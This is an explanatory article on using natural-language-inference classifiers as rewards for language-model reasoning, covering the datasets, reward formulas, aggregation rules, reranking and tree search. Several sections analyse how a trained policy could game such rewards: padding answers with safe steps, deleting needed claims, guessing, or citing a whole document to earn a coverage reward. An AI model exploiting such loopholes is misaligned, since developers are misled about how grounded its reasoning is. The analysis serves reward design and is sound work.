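# Entailment models as rewards against contradictory reasoning in language models, and where they fail

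## What entailment models do and how a reward uses them

Natural language inference (NLI), or recognising textual entailment, is the task of judging whether one text, the premise, which is taken as given, entails a second text, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). An entailment model is a classifier that takes such a pair and returns a probability for each verdict. Researchers built these models to study language understanding and later used them to score text written by language models. If the premise is a passage from a source and the hypothesis is one step of a language model's reasoning, the verdict indicates whether the step agrees with the passage. A program can convert that verdict into a numerical reward, which training or search can then increase.

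### Premise, hypothesis and verdict

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their crowd workers an example whose premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The premise entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the caption doesn't establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick.

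Entailment in this sense is looser than logical deduction. The workers relied on the caption and their knowledge of the world, and the labels meant "definitely true", "might be true" and "definitely false". Contradiction also assumes that both texts describe the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" conflict only if they are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by tying both sentences to one photograph. Reasoning steps and retrieved passages have no shared photograph, so a passage about last year's accounts may seem to contradict a step about this year's.

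People also disagree about the labels. Five annotators were unanimous on only 58% of the rechecked pairs. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.72 for entailment. It was lowest, at 0.60, for neutral, the label that marks a claim as unsupported.

### How a classifier learns the verdicts

Developers trained RoBERTa-large-mnli, a common choice for this work, in two stages. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes the first, general stage, in which a network of 355 million parameters learned to fill in hidden words in 160 gigabytes of English text. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developers trained it further on labelled premise–hypothesis pairs. It then chose the right verdict on 90.2% of the development pairs.

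Three corpora supply most such pairs. The Stanford corpus, SNLI, has 570,000 pairs built on photo captions, with premises of about 14 words. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) added MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs from ten genres that include telephone calls, government documents and fiction. Its premises are longer but still average only about 22 words. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the third corpus, ANLI. Workers were given a passage of several sentences and a target label, and wrote hypotheses until the current model misclassified one or they ran out of tries. Other people checked the misclassified pairs. Three rounds, each against a stronger model, produced about 163,000 training pairs.

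A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 31.1% on ANLI's test pairs, slightly worse than guessing among three labels. Adding ANLI and a fact-checking corpus to the training data raised this to 53.7%. A model had already misclassified these test pairs, so the scores don't estimate accuracy on ordinary text. They do show that a determined writer can find many errors to exploit, and a language model trained with the classifier as its reward could exploit them too. Microsoft Azure's *roberta-large-mnli* was fine-tuned on MultiNLI, according to its model card, so anyone who uses it unchanged gets a classifier that wasn't trained on ANLI's harder examples.

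The classifier's three probabilities add up to one. For the puppies sentence, they might be 0.07 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction (made-up but typical figures). Each is best read as an estimate of how likely an annotator is to choose that label. A 0.90 for entailment does not mean the hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true, and a 0.90 for contradiction does not measure how serious the error is.

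### Two verdicts or three

Some verifiers return only "entailed" or "not entailed". The classifier in Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, outputs the character 1 or 0, and the reward is the log-probability of the 1. The puppies and couch examples would both count as "not entailed", so the score doesn't show which one the caption contradicts.

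*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between contradicting a source and adding to it, using a news report of an earthquake north of Lucca, Italy. One summary says that the earthquake struck central Italy, which the report contradicts, and that at least seven people died, which the report does not mention. The metrics in use at the time counted both claims simply as inconsistencies.

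The loss is greater for reasoning than for summaries, because much reasoning text makes no claim about the evidence. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found sentences such as "Aha" and "Wait" and treated them as neutral. Their verifier, a language model used as judge, gives a sentence +1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, use a two-way rule that gives +1 to a sentence faithful to the context and −1 to anything else. The evidence often never mentions an invented detail, so the two-way rule penalizes it where a three-way rule would not. But the two-way rule also penalizes guesses and changes of plan, which a model may need to reason well.

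### Policy, reward and search

The evidence usually comes from retrieval-augmented generation: a search component fetches passages relevant to a question, and the language model writes its answer with those passages in its input. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, this rule for choosing the next move is the policy. A reward is a number attached to what the policy produces. Training samples outputs, scores them and shifts the probabilities so as to raise the expected reward,

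$$J(\theta)=\sum_y R(y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an output, $R(y)$ its reward and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ produces it. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this sum is just the probability of a correct answer.

Each update depends on the advantage, which is how much better or worse than expected an output scored. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and the group sets the expectation:

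$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. Every token gets the advantage of the answer it belongs to, so a false sentence in the correct answer also becomes more likely. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) measured this effect on sampled answers scored with a faithfulness reward. Of the sentences whose likelihood GRPO changed, it made 75.5% of the grounded ones more likely, but also 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

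Training of this kind usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each token, the penalty is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so a token that has become twice as likely adds about 0.69. The penalty keeps the model from abandoning fluent, informative writing for odd text that scores better.

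A reward is also useful without training the policy. In reranking, the policy writes several complete answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Tree search uses the reward earlier, while the answer is still being written. *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as the question, the current documents and the answer so far. From each state, the system can either continue the answer or retrieve more documents. It explores several continuations, scores them with RoBERTa-large-mnli, and searches more in the branches that score well. Both methods need extra computation for every question.

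### From captions to reasoning steps

Entailment rewards began as a correction to word-matching scores. In 2017 a standard reward for video captioning was CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with captions written by people. One generated caption described "a man and a whale" in a swimming pool, while the human caption described a man and a woman. The generated caption had a high CIDEr score of 192.5 but an entailment probability of only 0.02. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2017) therefore subtracted a fixed penalty from the CIDEr reward whenever the entailment probability fell below 0.33. This improved the captions slightly. When human judges compared 250 captions from models trained with and without the penalty, they found the corrected model's caption more relevant in 18.4% of cases and the other's in 11.6%, and saw no difference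 in 70%.

In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) used the entailment probability as a reward in its own right. They averaged the probability that a human-written summary entails each sentence of the generated summary. Because very short sentences had been getting misleadingly high scores, they multiplied this average by the length of the generated summary relative to the human one. Using the full article as the premise worked less well, most likely because the classifier had not been trained on premises that long. Dialogue researchers applied the same idea to keep chatbots from contradicting what they had already said about themselves.

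Roit and colleagues used the source article as the premise, so this stage of training needed no human summaries. In 2025, Li and Ng applied the check to single sentences of reasoning, with passages from a source such as Wikipedia as evidence. Several variants followed in 2026, including *StepGap*, which combines an entailment model with a language model to find gaps in multi-step question answering, and *MedAgent-R1*, which applies an entailment reward to medical reasoning.

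Over these years the premise changed as much as the hypothesis did. A caption or summary that a person wrote for the item in question is nearly always right, so agreement with it is a reasonable proxy for accuracy. Agreement with a passage from a search engine is weaker evidence, because the passage itself may be wrong.

### Why not reward the answer alone

The usual alternative is an outcome reward, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A process reward instead adds up scores for the intermediate steps. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when someone knows the right answer, but they don't check the claims made before the final answer.

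Small models show most clearly how much unfaithful reasoning goes unchecked. Nie and colleagues used a larger language model to judge the output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions about news articles. The judge rated 67.4% of the answers faithful to the article, but only 6% of the reasoning chains faithful in every sentence. The second test is strict, because one unfaithful sentence fails the whole chain. Counting only the sentences that mattered most to the answer raised the figure to 39.1%, still well below the 67.4% for answers.

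The same team also tested whether false steps matter when the final answer is correct. They took cases with correct answers and unfaithful reasoning, and had another model write new questions about the false steps. The small model gave unfaithful answers 59.5% of the time. This is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate, because the researchers picked the most damaging of five candidate questions in each case. Still, the result suggests that the false steps reflect real misreadings of the article.

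Step scores also give a model more signal to learn from. Li and Ng show that if a model finds the right answer with probability $p$, the basic training signal is zero on every attempt that fails. From their derivation, the variance of the signal relative to its squared mean is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 when half the attempts succeed and 99 when one in a hundred does. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal at all unless its steps are also scored.

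The drawback is a less trustworthy score. Checking an answer against a known solution is hard to fool, but *VeriGate* (2026) points out that models that score steps are themselves trained and can be biased, badly calibrated and open to exploitation.

### Grounded, true, valid, faithful

A reasoning step can be good in four separate ways. It is grounded if the retrieved evidence supports it, and true if it describes the world correctly. It is logically valid if it follows from the steps before it, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

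Suppose a user writes, "I'll be at the museum at half past nine on Tuesday, that's fine, isn't it?" The system retrieves an old guide with the line "The museum opens at nine on weekdays." The model reasons: "The museum has a café. Therefore it opens at nine on weekdays. So half past nine is fine." The guide entails the middle step, so that step should score close to the maximum. But the step is false, because the museum now opens at ten, and it doesn't follow from the museum having a café. Suppose also that the model would have agreed to any time the user proposed, so the opening hours played no part in its answer. None of these problems can affect the score, because the entailment model's only inputs are the line from the guide and the step. If the model had correctly written "The museum opens at ten on weekdays", the entailment model would probably have labeled the step a contradiction,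 and the reward would have penalized it.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system checks adherence to the retrieved text but does not verify that the text is accurate. A better entailment model would not narrow this gap between grounding and truth, though a better source would.

Validity needs a separate check. *LogicTrack* (2026) gives each step a weighted sum of two scores. The first is 1 if every assertion is supported by the premises or is acceptable common sense, and the assertions are consistent with one another. The second is 1 if a formal logic solver confirms that the conclusion follows. A step can pass either check and fail the other. A sound conclusion drawn from two passages may not be supported by either passage alone, and an entailment model that compares it with one passage at a time will tend to return neutral.

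The fourth property is the easiest to confuse with the first, because researchers use the word "faithful" for both. Nie and colleagues use it to mean agreement with the context. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a causality reward, belongs to a line of work on whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer. Comparing two texts cannot show this, so testing it requires an intervention, such as removing or altering a step to see whether the answer changes.

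## Turning entailment scores into a reward for reasoning steps

An entailment model compares one premise with one hypothesis. A reasoning chain may contain twenty sentences, and a search component may return ten snippets to check them against, which makes two hundred comparisons with three probabilities each. To turn these into a reward, a developer has to split the output into steps, make each step readable on its own, choose the snippets, score each pair, combine the scores over snippets and then over steps, and decide how much weight to give each verdict. These choices can determine whether a contradiction lowers the policy's reward.

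### The Self-Correcting RAG formula

Xu and colleagues printed a complete version of the calculation in an April 2026 preprint on their system, Self-Correcting RAG, and kept it in the conference paper that July. They split the answer $y$ into $L$ sentences $u_1,\dots,u_L$, pair each sentence with every snippet $e$ in the evidence set $E$, and compute

$$R(y)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max_{e\in E}\left[1.0\,P_{\text{ent}}(e,u_l)-0.2\,P_{\text{neu}}(e,u_l)-2.0\,P_{\text{con}}(e,u_l)\right].$$

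The expression in brackets gives one pair a weighted score, with full credit for entailment, a small penalty for neutral and a large one for contradiction. Each sentence gets its highest score across the snippets, and the reward is the average of these scores over all sentences. It can range from −2 to 1.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) had used the same two operations to check summaries. It compared every summary sentence with every sentence of the source article, kept the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, and averaged the results. It had no penalties, so an irrelevant sentence in the article got a low entailment probability and did not affect the maximum. Xu and colleagues put penalties inside the maximum, which changes how it behaves, as the arithmetic below shows.

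### Splitting the output into readable steps

Most entailment models are better suited to short units because they were trained on short pairs. In one SummaC example, the article did not support the last sentence of a three-sentence summary. When the researchers gave the classifier the whole article and the whole summary, it returned a 0.91 probability of entailment. When they gave it sentence pairs, the unsupported sentence never scored above 0.04.

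The same pattern held on six collections of human-checked summaries when the classifier was trained on MultiNLI. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries so that guessing scores 50%, rose from 56.4% with whole texts to 70.3% with sentence pairs. But after further training on VitaminC, a fact-verification corpus, the classifier scored 72.1% with both. Developers therefore have less reason to split up the evidence if their verifier handles long premises well.

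A sentence can still be too large a unit to score. If a guide lists the museum's opening time as nine but doesn't mention a café, it supports only half of "The museum opens at nine and has a café", and a single verdict can't show that. Splitting the sentence into two atomic claims gives each its own score.

Splitting text into sentences also removes the context that made it clear. In one of Xu and colleagues' worked cases, the question is which magazine is older, *The American Conservative* or *The Weekly Standard*. One snippet dates the former to 2002, and another dates the latter to 1995. Suppose the policy writes, "*The American Conservative* came first. It dates from 1995." The second sentence is false, but on its own it doesn't show which magazine "it" refers to. When the classifier compares that sentence with the snippet on *The Weekly Standard*, it will probably return entailment,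 and the maximum will select that score. The usual remedy is to have a language model replace pronouns with names before scoring, but that model may pick the wrong magazine or correct the claim as it rewrites it.

Short answers need similar treatment. Even a good answer such as "*The Weekly Standard*" is not a statement, so a snippet can't entail it. The program has to turn it into one, such as "*The Weekly Standard* is older than *The American Conservative*."

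Other sentences make no claim about the evidence. *Think Wider, Detect Sharper* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) includes a reasoning trace in which a model says that two sentences of a document "might be conflicting—wait, let me check... yes, they are." A splitter could divide this into a guess, a plan and a confirmation that can't be understood without the guess. No snippet entails or contradicts the plan, "wait, let me check", so it scores about −0.2 under the published weights.

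That penalty adds up. Five supported steps at 0.9 each average 0.9. Adding five remarks of this kind at −0.23 each lowers the average to 0.34, although none of the statements is false. Setting the neutral weight to zero raises it only to about 0.45, because the remarks still count in $L$. Restoring 0.9 requires leaving them out of the count. To do that, the program must first classify which sentences make factual claims, and a false claim mislabeled as a plan would not be scored at all.

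### Choosing the snippets

A step can be rewarded only if the search component has found evidence for it. Across six question-answering datasets, Xu and colleagues' selector retrieved an average of 72.0% of the relevant passages. A correct step would be scored as neutral if its only supporting passage was missing, which is a good reason to keep the neutral penalty small.

Their selector also affects which passages the maximum is taken over. It groups passages whose similarity is at least 0.82 and takes no more than one from each group, within a budget of 1,500 tokens, or about five passages. This solved a problem in the magazine case, where ordinary retrieval had filled all three places with passages about *The American Conservative*. The other magazine's date was missing from the policy's input, so the policy guessed the 1950s. But most passages in a varied set have nothing to do with any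 given step, so irrelevant premises are the normal case for this reward.

More snippets also require more computation, because each step is compared with every snippet. On one graphics processor, with articles of about 33 sentences, Laban and colleagues could check about 430 articles a minute by comparing sentence pairs and 6,200 by comparing whole texts. This difference in speed can determine which method to use during training, when the policy writes many answers to every question.

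### Combining the verdicts on one step

Take a step that one snippet flatly contradicts, with probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.03 for neutral and 0.95 for contradiction. Its weighted score is

$$0.02-0.2\times0.03-2\times0.95\approx-1.89.$$

Now add a snippet about something else, for which the classifier returns 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. The score for this pair is

$$0.02-0.2\times0.95-2\times0.03=-0.23.$$

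The formula keeps the higher score, so the step gets −0.23 and nearly all of the penalty disappears. A heavier penalty would not fix this, because the formula would still keep the irrelevant snippet's score. With a contradiction weight of −10, for example, the contradicting snippet scores −9.49 and the irrelevant one −0.47.

The reward still has some value. A supported step scores about 0.9, far above −0.23, so search and training would favour supported steps over contradicted ones. This may be enough to explain why Xu and colleagues measured fewer contradictions when they used the reward. But with one irrelevant snippet, the formula no longer distinguishes contradicting the evidence from going beyond it, so a three-way classifier works much like a two-way one.

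All of this follows from the printed formula, but the code may work differently. In their implementation notes, Xu and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum for a single premise, with no maximum. Their worked cases fit neither version. The false claim that *The Weekly Standard* dates from 1955 gets a contradiction probability of 0.99 and a reward of −1.0. With the published weights, the contradicting snippet alone would give about −1.98. If the classifier found the snippet on the other magazine neutral, the maximum would give about −0.2. The figures may be simplified illustrations. The paper names a code repository, and anyone reusing the reward should check which rule the code applies.

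An alternative is to look for the strongest support and the strongest contradiction separately:

$$s(u)=\max_{e\in E}P_{\text{ent}}(e,u)-2\max_{e\in E}P_{\text{con}}(e,u).$$

For the contradicted step this gives $0.02-2\times0.95=-1.88$, and the irrelevant snippet doesn't change the result. The table compares the two rules on two snippets, using the probabilities above for neutral and contradiction, and 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 for entailment.

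| Verdicts from the two snippets | Maximum of the weighted scores | Separate maxima |
|---|---|---|
| entailment, neutral | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| neutral, neutral | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| contradiction, neutral | −0.23 | −1.88 |
| entailment, contradiction | 0.90 | −0.95 |

Taking separate maxima leaves unsupported steps with almost no penalty. To keep the small penalty, a developer can subtract 0.2 times the lowest neutral probability across the snippets, which is high only if every snippet is neutral.

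False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction for 2% of pairs. With ten snippets and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, for a single step and about 87% for a ten-step answer. Errors on similar snippets tend to occur together, so the real figures would probably be lower, but still well above 2%. One false alarm is enough to lower a supported step's reward from 0.89 to −0.95, whereas the published formula would keep it at 0.90. Each rule handles cases that the other handles badly, so the better choice depends on how often the classifier raises false alarms on irrelevant text.

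Both rules rely on single extreme values, which Laban and colleagues identified as a weakness of their own method of taking the maximum. As an alternative, they counted how many article sentences fell into each of 50 score bands and trained a layer to turn these counts into one score. Average balanced accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.4%, although it fell from 70.4% to 64.7% on one of the six collections. The layer has only 50 weights and needed 10,000 synthetic training examples, so a similar layer for contradiction scores would be easy to try.

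### Combining the scores of all steps

Averaging over steps weakens the penalty again. Suppose nine steps score 0.9 each and one contradicted step gets its full −1.89. The average is

$$\frac{9\times0.9-1.89}{10}\approx0.62.$$

Adding ten more safe steps raises the score to 0.76, even though the contradiction remains. Deleting the contradictory step raises it to 0.9. If an irrelevant snippet has already reduced the penalty to −0.23, the ten-step answer starts at 0.79, and the contradiction lowers its score by only 0.11.

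Deleting a false sentence improves an answer, so developers often want the reward to encourage it. But the score also rises when the deleted sentence was true and necessary but had no support in the snippets. In the SummaC example, removing the unsupported third sentence raises the summary's score from 0.67 to 0.985. Because the average doesn't measure completeness, a single sentence copied from a snippet could score higher than a full and careful answer. This kind of entailment reward therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether the output answers the question.

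*Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared averaging with a stricter rule that takes the lowest entailment score of any part. For the ten weighted scores above, the lowest-score rule gives −1.89 no matter how many safe steps surround the bad one, so padding no longer helps. But one false alarm now determines the reward for the entire output, as does one unfiltered "wait, let me check". The rule also gives the same score to an answer with one contradiction and an answer with five, so a policy that corrects four of the five earns no more reward.

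Summing the scores instead of averaging them increases the reward gained from padding. The ten steps total 6.21, and adding ten more safe steps raises the total to 15.21.

Training can also use each step's score separately. Li and Ng, for instance, use their +1, 0 and −1 as separate rewards for separate sentences, so safe steps elsewhere can't dilute the penalty for a contradicted step. Reranking complete answers requires combining the scores, because the system needs one number per answer to compare them.

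### Setting the weights

The weights decide how sure the policy should be before it commits itself to a claim. Suppose it can either make a specific claim, which the evidence supports with probability $q$ and otherwise contradicts, or write something vague that comes out as neutral. If the classifier is always right and certain, the claim has the higher expected score when

$$q>\frac{w_{\text{neu}}-w_{\text{con}}}{w_{\text{ent}}-w_{\text{con}}}.$$

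With Xu and colleagues' weights, the threshold is $1.8/3=0.6$. With weights of +1, 0 and −1, it is 0.5. In law or medicine, where a wrong claim may do far more harm than a vague one, a developer might want a threshold of 0.9, which requires a contradiction weight of −9 if neutral steps score 0.

This only works if the penalty remains after the scores are combined across snippets. The printed formula takes the maximum, so with one irrelevant snippet present, a contradicted step and a neutral one both score about −0.2. The threshold for guessing then falls to zero, making any guess with some chance of support worthwhile. Xu and colleagues' prompt also encourages guessing, since it tells the policy to offer a speculative conclusion when the documents contain no direct answer and never to return "unknown".

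There is little published evidence on the best values. Xu and colleagues report that a severe contradiction penalty is necessary and that milder ones led to more hallucinated content, but they give no figures for other weights. Their finding is somewhat hard to reconcile with their printed formula, in which the size of the penalty matters little unless every snippet contradicts the step. This is another reason to suspect that the program doesn't follow the formula.

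Laban and colleagues tested the three verdicts more systematically by training versions of their learned layer on different combinations. Adding the contradiction probability to the entailment probability raised accuracy from 72.6% to 73.0% with a MultiNLI classifier and from 69.2% to 70.2% with an ANLI classifier, but lowered it from 74.4% to 74.0% with their best classifier. The task was to separate consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, and it counted summaries that added facts as inconsistent, along with those that contradicted the article. It therefore could not show much benefit from telling added facts apart from contradictions. The distinction matters more for a reasoning reward, which has to allow steps that state plans.

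The right reward for a neutral step depends on why it is neutral. A plan should probably receive no penalty and stay out of the average. An invented detail deserves a penalty, a correct fact whose source the search component missed deserves none, and a correct inference from two snippets deserves credit. The entailment model labels all four neutral, so choosing a single weight for neutral steps means guessing which kind is most common.

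### Support spread over several snippets

In Xu and colleagues' other worked example, the question is whether Eric Schmidt or Larry Page was chief executive of Google for longer. One snippet gives Schmidt's term as 2001 to 2011, and another gives Page's as 2011 to 2015. The step "Eric Schmidt served longer than Larry Page" is correct, but neither snippet establishes it alone. An accurate classifier would return neutral for each snippet, and the printed formula would penalize the step by about 0.2. In the published trace, however, the step gets an entailment probability of 0.99, which makes sense only if the classifier was given both snippets together.

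Joining snippets into one premise works as long as the premise stays short. Laban and colleagues found that blocks of two neighbouring sentences did slightly better than single sentences (71.2% against 70.3% with the MultiNLI classifier and the simple maximum). But a reasoning step often combines facts from different documents, and trying every pair of ten snippets adds 45 premises to check for each step, each of which can raise a false alarm. Joining all ten into one premise avoids these extra checks, but the same classifier did barely better than chance on long inputs.

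Splitting the reasoning into smaller steps is often easier than combining the evidence. If the policy first writes "Schmidt was chief executive from 2001 to 2011" and then "Page was chief executive from 2011 to 2015", each step has a snippet that entails it. A later step that compares the lengths of their tenures can then use those two steps as its premise. Checking that comparison tests validity rather than grounding, and it requires the verifier to subtract dates, so a calculator or a logic solver may be more reliable here than a classifier. Any mistake in the two earlier steps carries over to the comparison, so they need to pass their own checks first.

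### Sources that disagree

Under the maximum, two contradictory steps can both score highly, even in the same answer. Suppose the search component returns the old guide, which lists the museum's weekday opening time as nine, and a current web page that lists it as ten. The step "The museum opens at nine on weekdays" scores 0.90 because the guide supports it, and "The museum opens at ten on weekdays" scores 0.90 because the web page supports it. An answer that contains both steps also averages 0.90.

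Taking separate maxima gives each step −0.95, so the correct step is penalized as much as the outdated one. The table above also shows that neither rule can distinguish a real conflict between sources from a false alarm, because both cases produce one strong entailment score and one strong contradiction score.

The policy's most useful output may be "The guide gives nine, but the museum's website gives ten." Neither snippet entails the whole sentence, so under the maximum it would probably score about −0.23, well below a confident statement of either time. Splitting it into two claims helps if each snippet's text includes its source and date, because the classifier can then check a claim such as "the guide gives nine" against them.

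Deciding which source to believe is a separate task that has to come before scoring. A developer can rank conflicting snippets by date or authority and drop the lower-ranked ones, or withhold the reward wherever snippets conflict. Xu and colleagues' selector may happen to remove some conflicts, because two versions of the same page are likely to be similar enough to fall into one group, from which at most one passage survives. But it selects for relevance and variety, not date, so it may keep the outdated version. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that strict filtering could discard minority opinions.

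Finding the conflicts is feasible but error-prone. 中島, 田宮 and 柿崎 (2026) looked for contradictory records in a retrieval database. Their paper, *意味的類似度とNLIによる候補絞り込みを用いたRAGデータベースのレコード間矛盾検知*, is in Japanese and comes from NEC. They took 250 documents and had a language model write a contradictory version of each. They paired each record with its five nearest neighbours, split the records into sentences, and scored each pair of records by the highest contradiction probability among its sentence pairs. Pairs that scored above 0.7 went to a larger language model for a final decision.

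This filter reduced the text the larger model had to process by about a third, compared with sending it every candidate pair. The share of flagged pairs that were planted conflicts rose from 35% to 43%, while the share of planted conflicts found fell from 95% to 90%. Because more than half of the pairs flagged after two checks were still not planted conflicts, a system that silently deleted one record from every flagged pair would lose a good deal of sound evidence.

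### Checking steps against one another

An answer can contradict itself, for example by giving the opening time as both nine and ten, so checking its steps against the evidence isn't enough. To catch this, the program can use earlier steps as premises and each new step as a hypothesis, and penalise contradictions. This needs no retrieved evidence, so it also covers steps that the snippets don't address.

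A chain of $n$ steps has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to compare, which is 45 for ten steps and 190 for twenty. At 2% false alarms per pair, again assuming independent errors, a consistent chain has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm at ten steps and a 98% chance at twenty. A high threshold, or a second verifier for the flagged pairs, is therefore nearly necessary.

Some contradictions between steps are signs of good reasoning. A model that writes "The museum opens at nine", then "Wait, let me check", then "No, it opens at ten" has contradicted itself to correct a mistake. Penalizing this would teach it to keep its first guess. The same problem arises with suppositions, since an argument may assume something in order to refute it. The program should therefore compare only the steps that the policy still asserts when it gives its answer, which requires tracking retractions.

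Pairwise checks also miss contradictions that appear only when three or more sentences are read together. Consider "The café opens only when the shop is open", "The shop closes on Mondays" and "We can have lunch at the café on Monday". Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Chen and colleagues raise this objection and have a language model read the whole text instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on stories and articles into which another model had introduced contradictions. Part of the reward was the share of the document's numbered sentences that the model referred to while reasoning, because earlier failures had often come from overlooking a relevant sentence.

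On ContraDoc, a set of documents with human-annotated contradictions, the training raised accuracy from 38.5% to 51.1%. When the model was run repeatedly on the same documents, the share of cases where two runs were both right or both wrong rose from 59.6% to 76.2%. A model with these figures would be quite noisy as a verifier inside a reward, because the same chain of reasoning could pass on one run and fail on the next. The coverage reward also has a loophole. A reference to a range of sentences counts for every sentence in it, so under the printed definition a model could earn the full coverage reward by citing the whole document once.

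## Guiding a search for answers with the reward

Reranking, which keeps the highest-scoring of several complete answers, is the simplest use of an entailment reward. It works only if a good answer is among the candidates and the entailment model ranks it above the bad ones.

### Keeping the best of several answers

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried this on news summaries, using the scoring rule that SummaC later adopted. They compared rankings on 107 articles, each with five candidate summaries that included both correct and incorrect ones. The summarizer itself ranked an incorrect summary first for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking with BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, lowered this to 28.0%. Reranking with the four older entailment models gave rates from 38.3% to 51.4%, and a random order gave 50.7%.

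The researchers then reranked summaries of new articles with ESIM, one of the older models, because they didn't have the BERT version. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Reranking made 14 summaries worse and 11 better, so the rise may be due to chance. But this test also used a hundred candidates per article instead of five, so there were many more incorrect summaries that ESIM could overrate.

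One of their examples shows how badly a classifier can overrate a sentence. An article reported that the home built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. A candidate summary claimed that "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing." All five classifiers gave this an entailment probability of at least 96%.

These error rates are out of date. Barrantes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, repeated the ranking task with newer classifiers fine-tuned on ANLI and found them significantly more accurate. But reranking still favors candidates that the classifier mistakenly scores too high.

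### Searching for a proof

Reranking can't help if every candidate goes wrong at an early step. A search that scores unfinished answers can drop a bad start and extend other candidates instead. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) introduces such a system, NLProofS. It receives a statement and 25 sentences, some irrelevant, and has to show how the statement follows from the relevant ones.

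Its verifier is a RoBERTa model that reads all the premises of a step together, so it can score a conclusion highly even when it depends on two facts. A proof's score is the score of its weakest step. The program starts from a complete first attempt, picks part of it, generates alternative next steps, and keeps any step that raises the score of its conclusion. It stops when no new step raises a score.

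NLProofS got 33.3% of expert-written proofs entirely right with the search and 31.8% without it. The search raised the time per problem from 2.2 to 4.4 seconds, and the gain in accuracy is about the size of the variation between training runs. The full system averaged the verifier's score with the generator's probability for each step. Searching on the verifier's score alone lowered the result to 29.7%, which is worse than not searching.

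The weak point was the generator's candidate steps. A nearly perfect verifier would have added only 0.8 points, while a generator that always included the correct steps among its proposals would have added 29.2. Search did far better on RuleTaker, raising the share of correct answers from 64.3% to 99.3%. RuleTaker is a collection of simple machine-written sentences where some statements are false or can't be proved. The generator could not reject false statements by itself because it had never seen an invalid step in training, but the verifier was highly accurate on such sentences.

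### How the tree search works

Xu and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial answers and uses the rewards of earlier attempts to choose which part of the tree to explore next. Each attempt, called a simulation, has four stages: selection, expansion, rollout and backpropagation.

Selection starts at the root, which holds the question and the first set of documents. From each state $s$, the program follows the action $a$ with the highest value of

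$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward of earlier simulations that took action $a$ in state $s$, $P(a\mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives that action, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$, set to 1.4, scales this bonus.

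Suppose the search has left a state nine times, eight times along branch A with an average reward of 0.6 and once along branch B with a reward of 0.2. The policy gives each branch a probability of 0.5. Branch A scores $0.6+0.7\times3/9\approx0.83$ and branch B scores $0.2+0.7\times3/2=1.25$, so the search tries B again despite its lower average reward.

When selection reaches a state that the search has not yet extended, expansion adds new branches. The policy samples three continuations of the answer, and the program may also add branches that retrieve more documents. In the rollout, the policy completes an answer from one of the new states, and the entailment reward scores the whole answer. Backpropagation then updates the average of every action on the path:

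$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\frac{N(s,a)\,Q(s,a)+R}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

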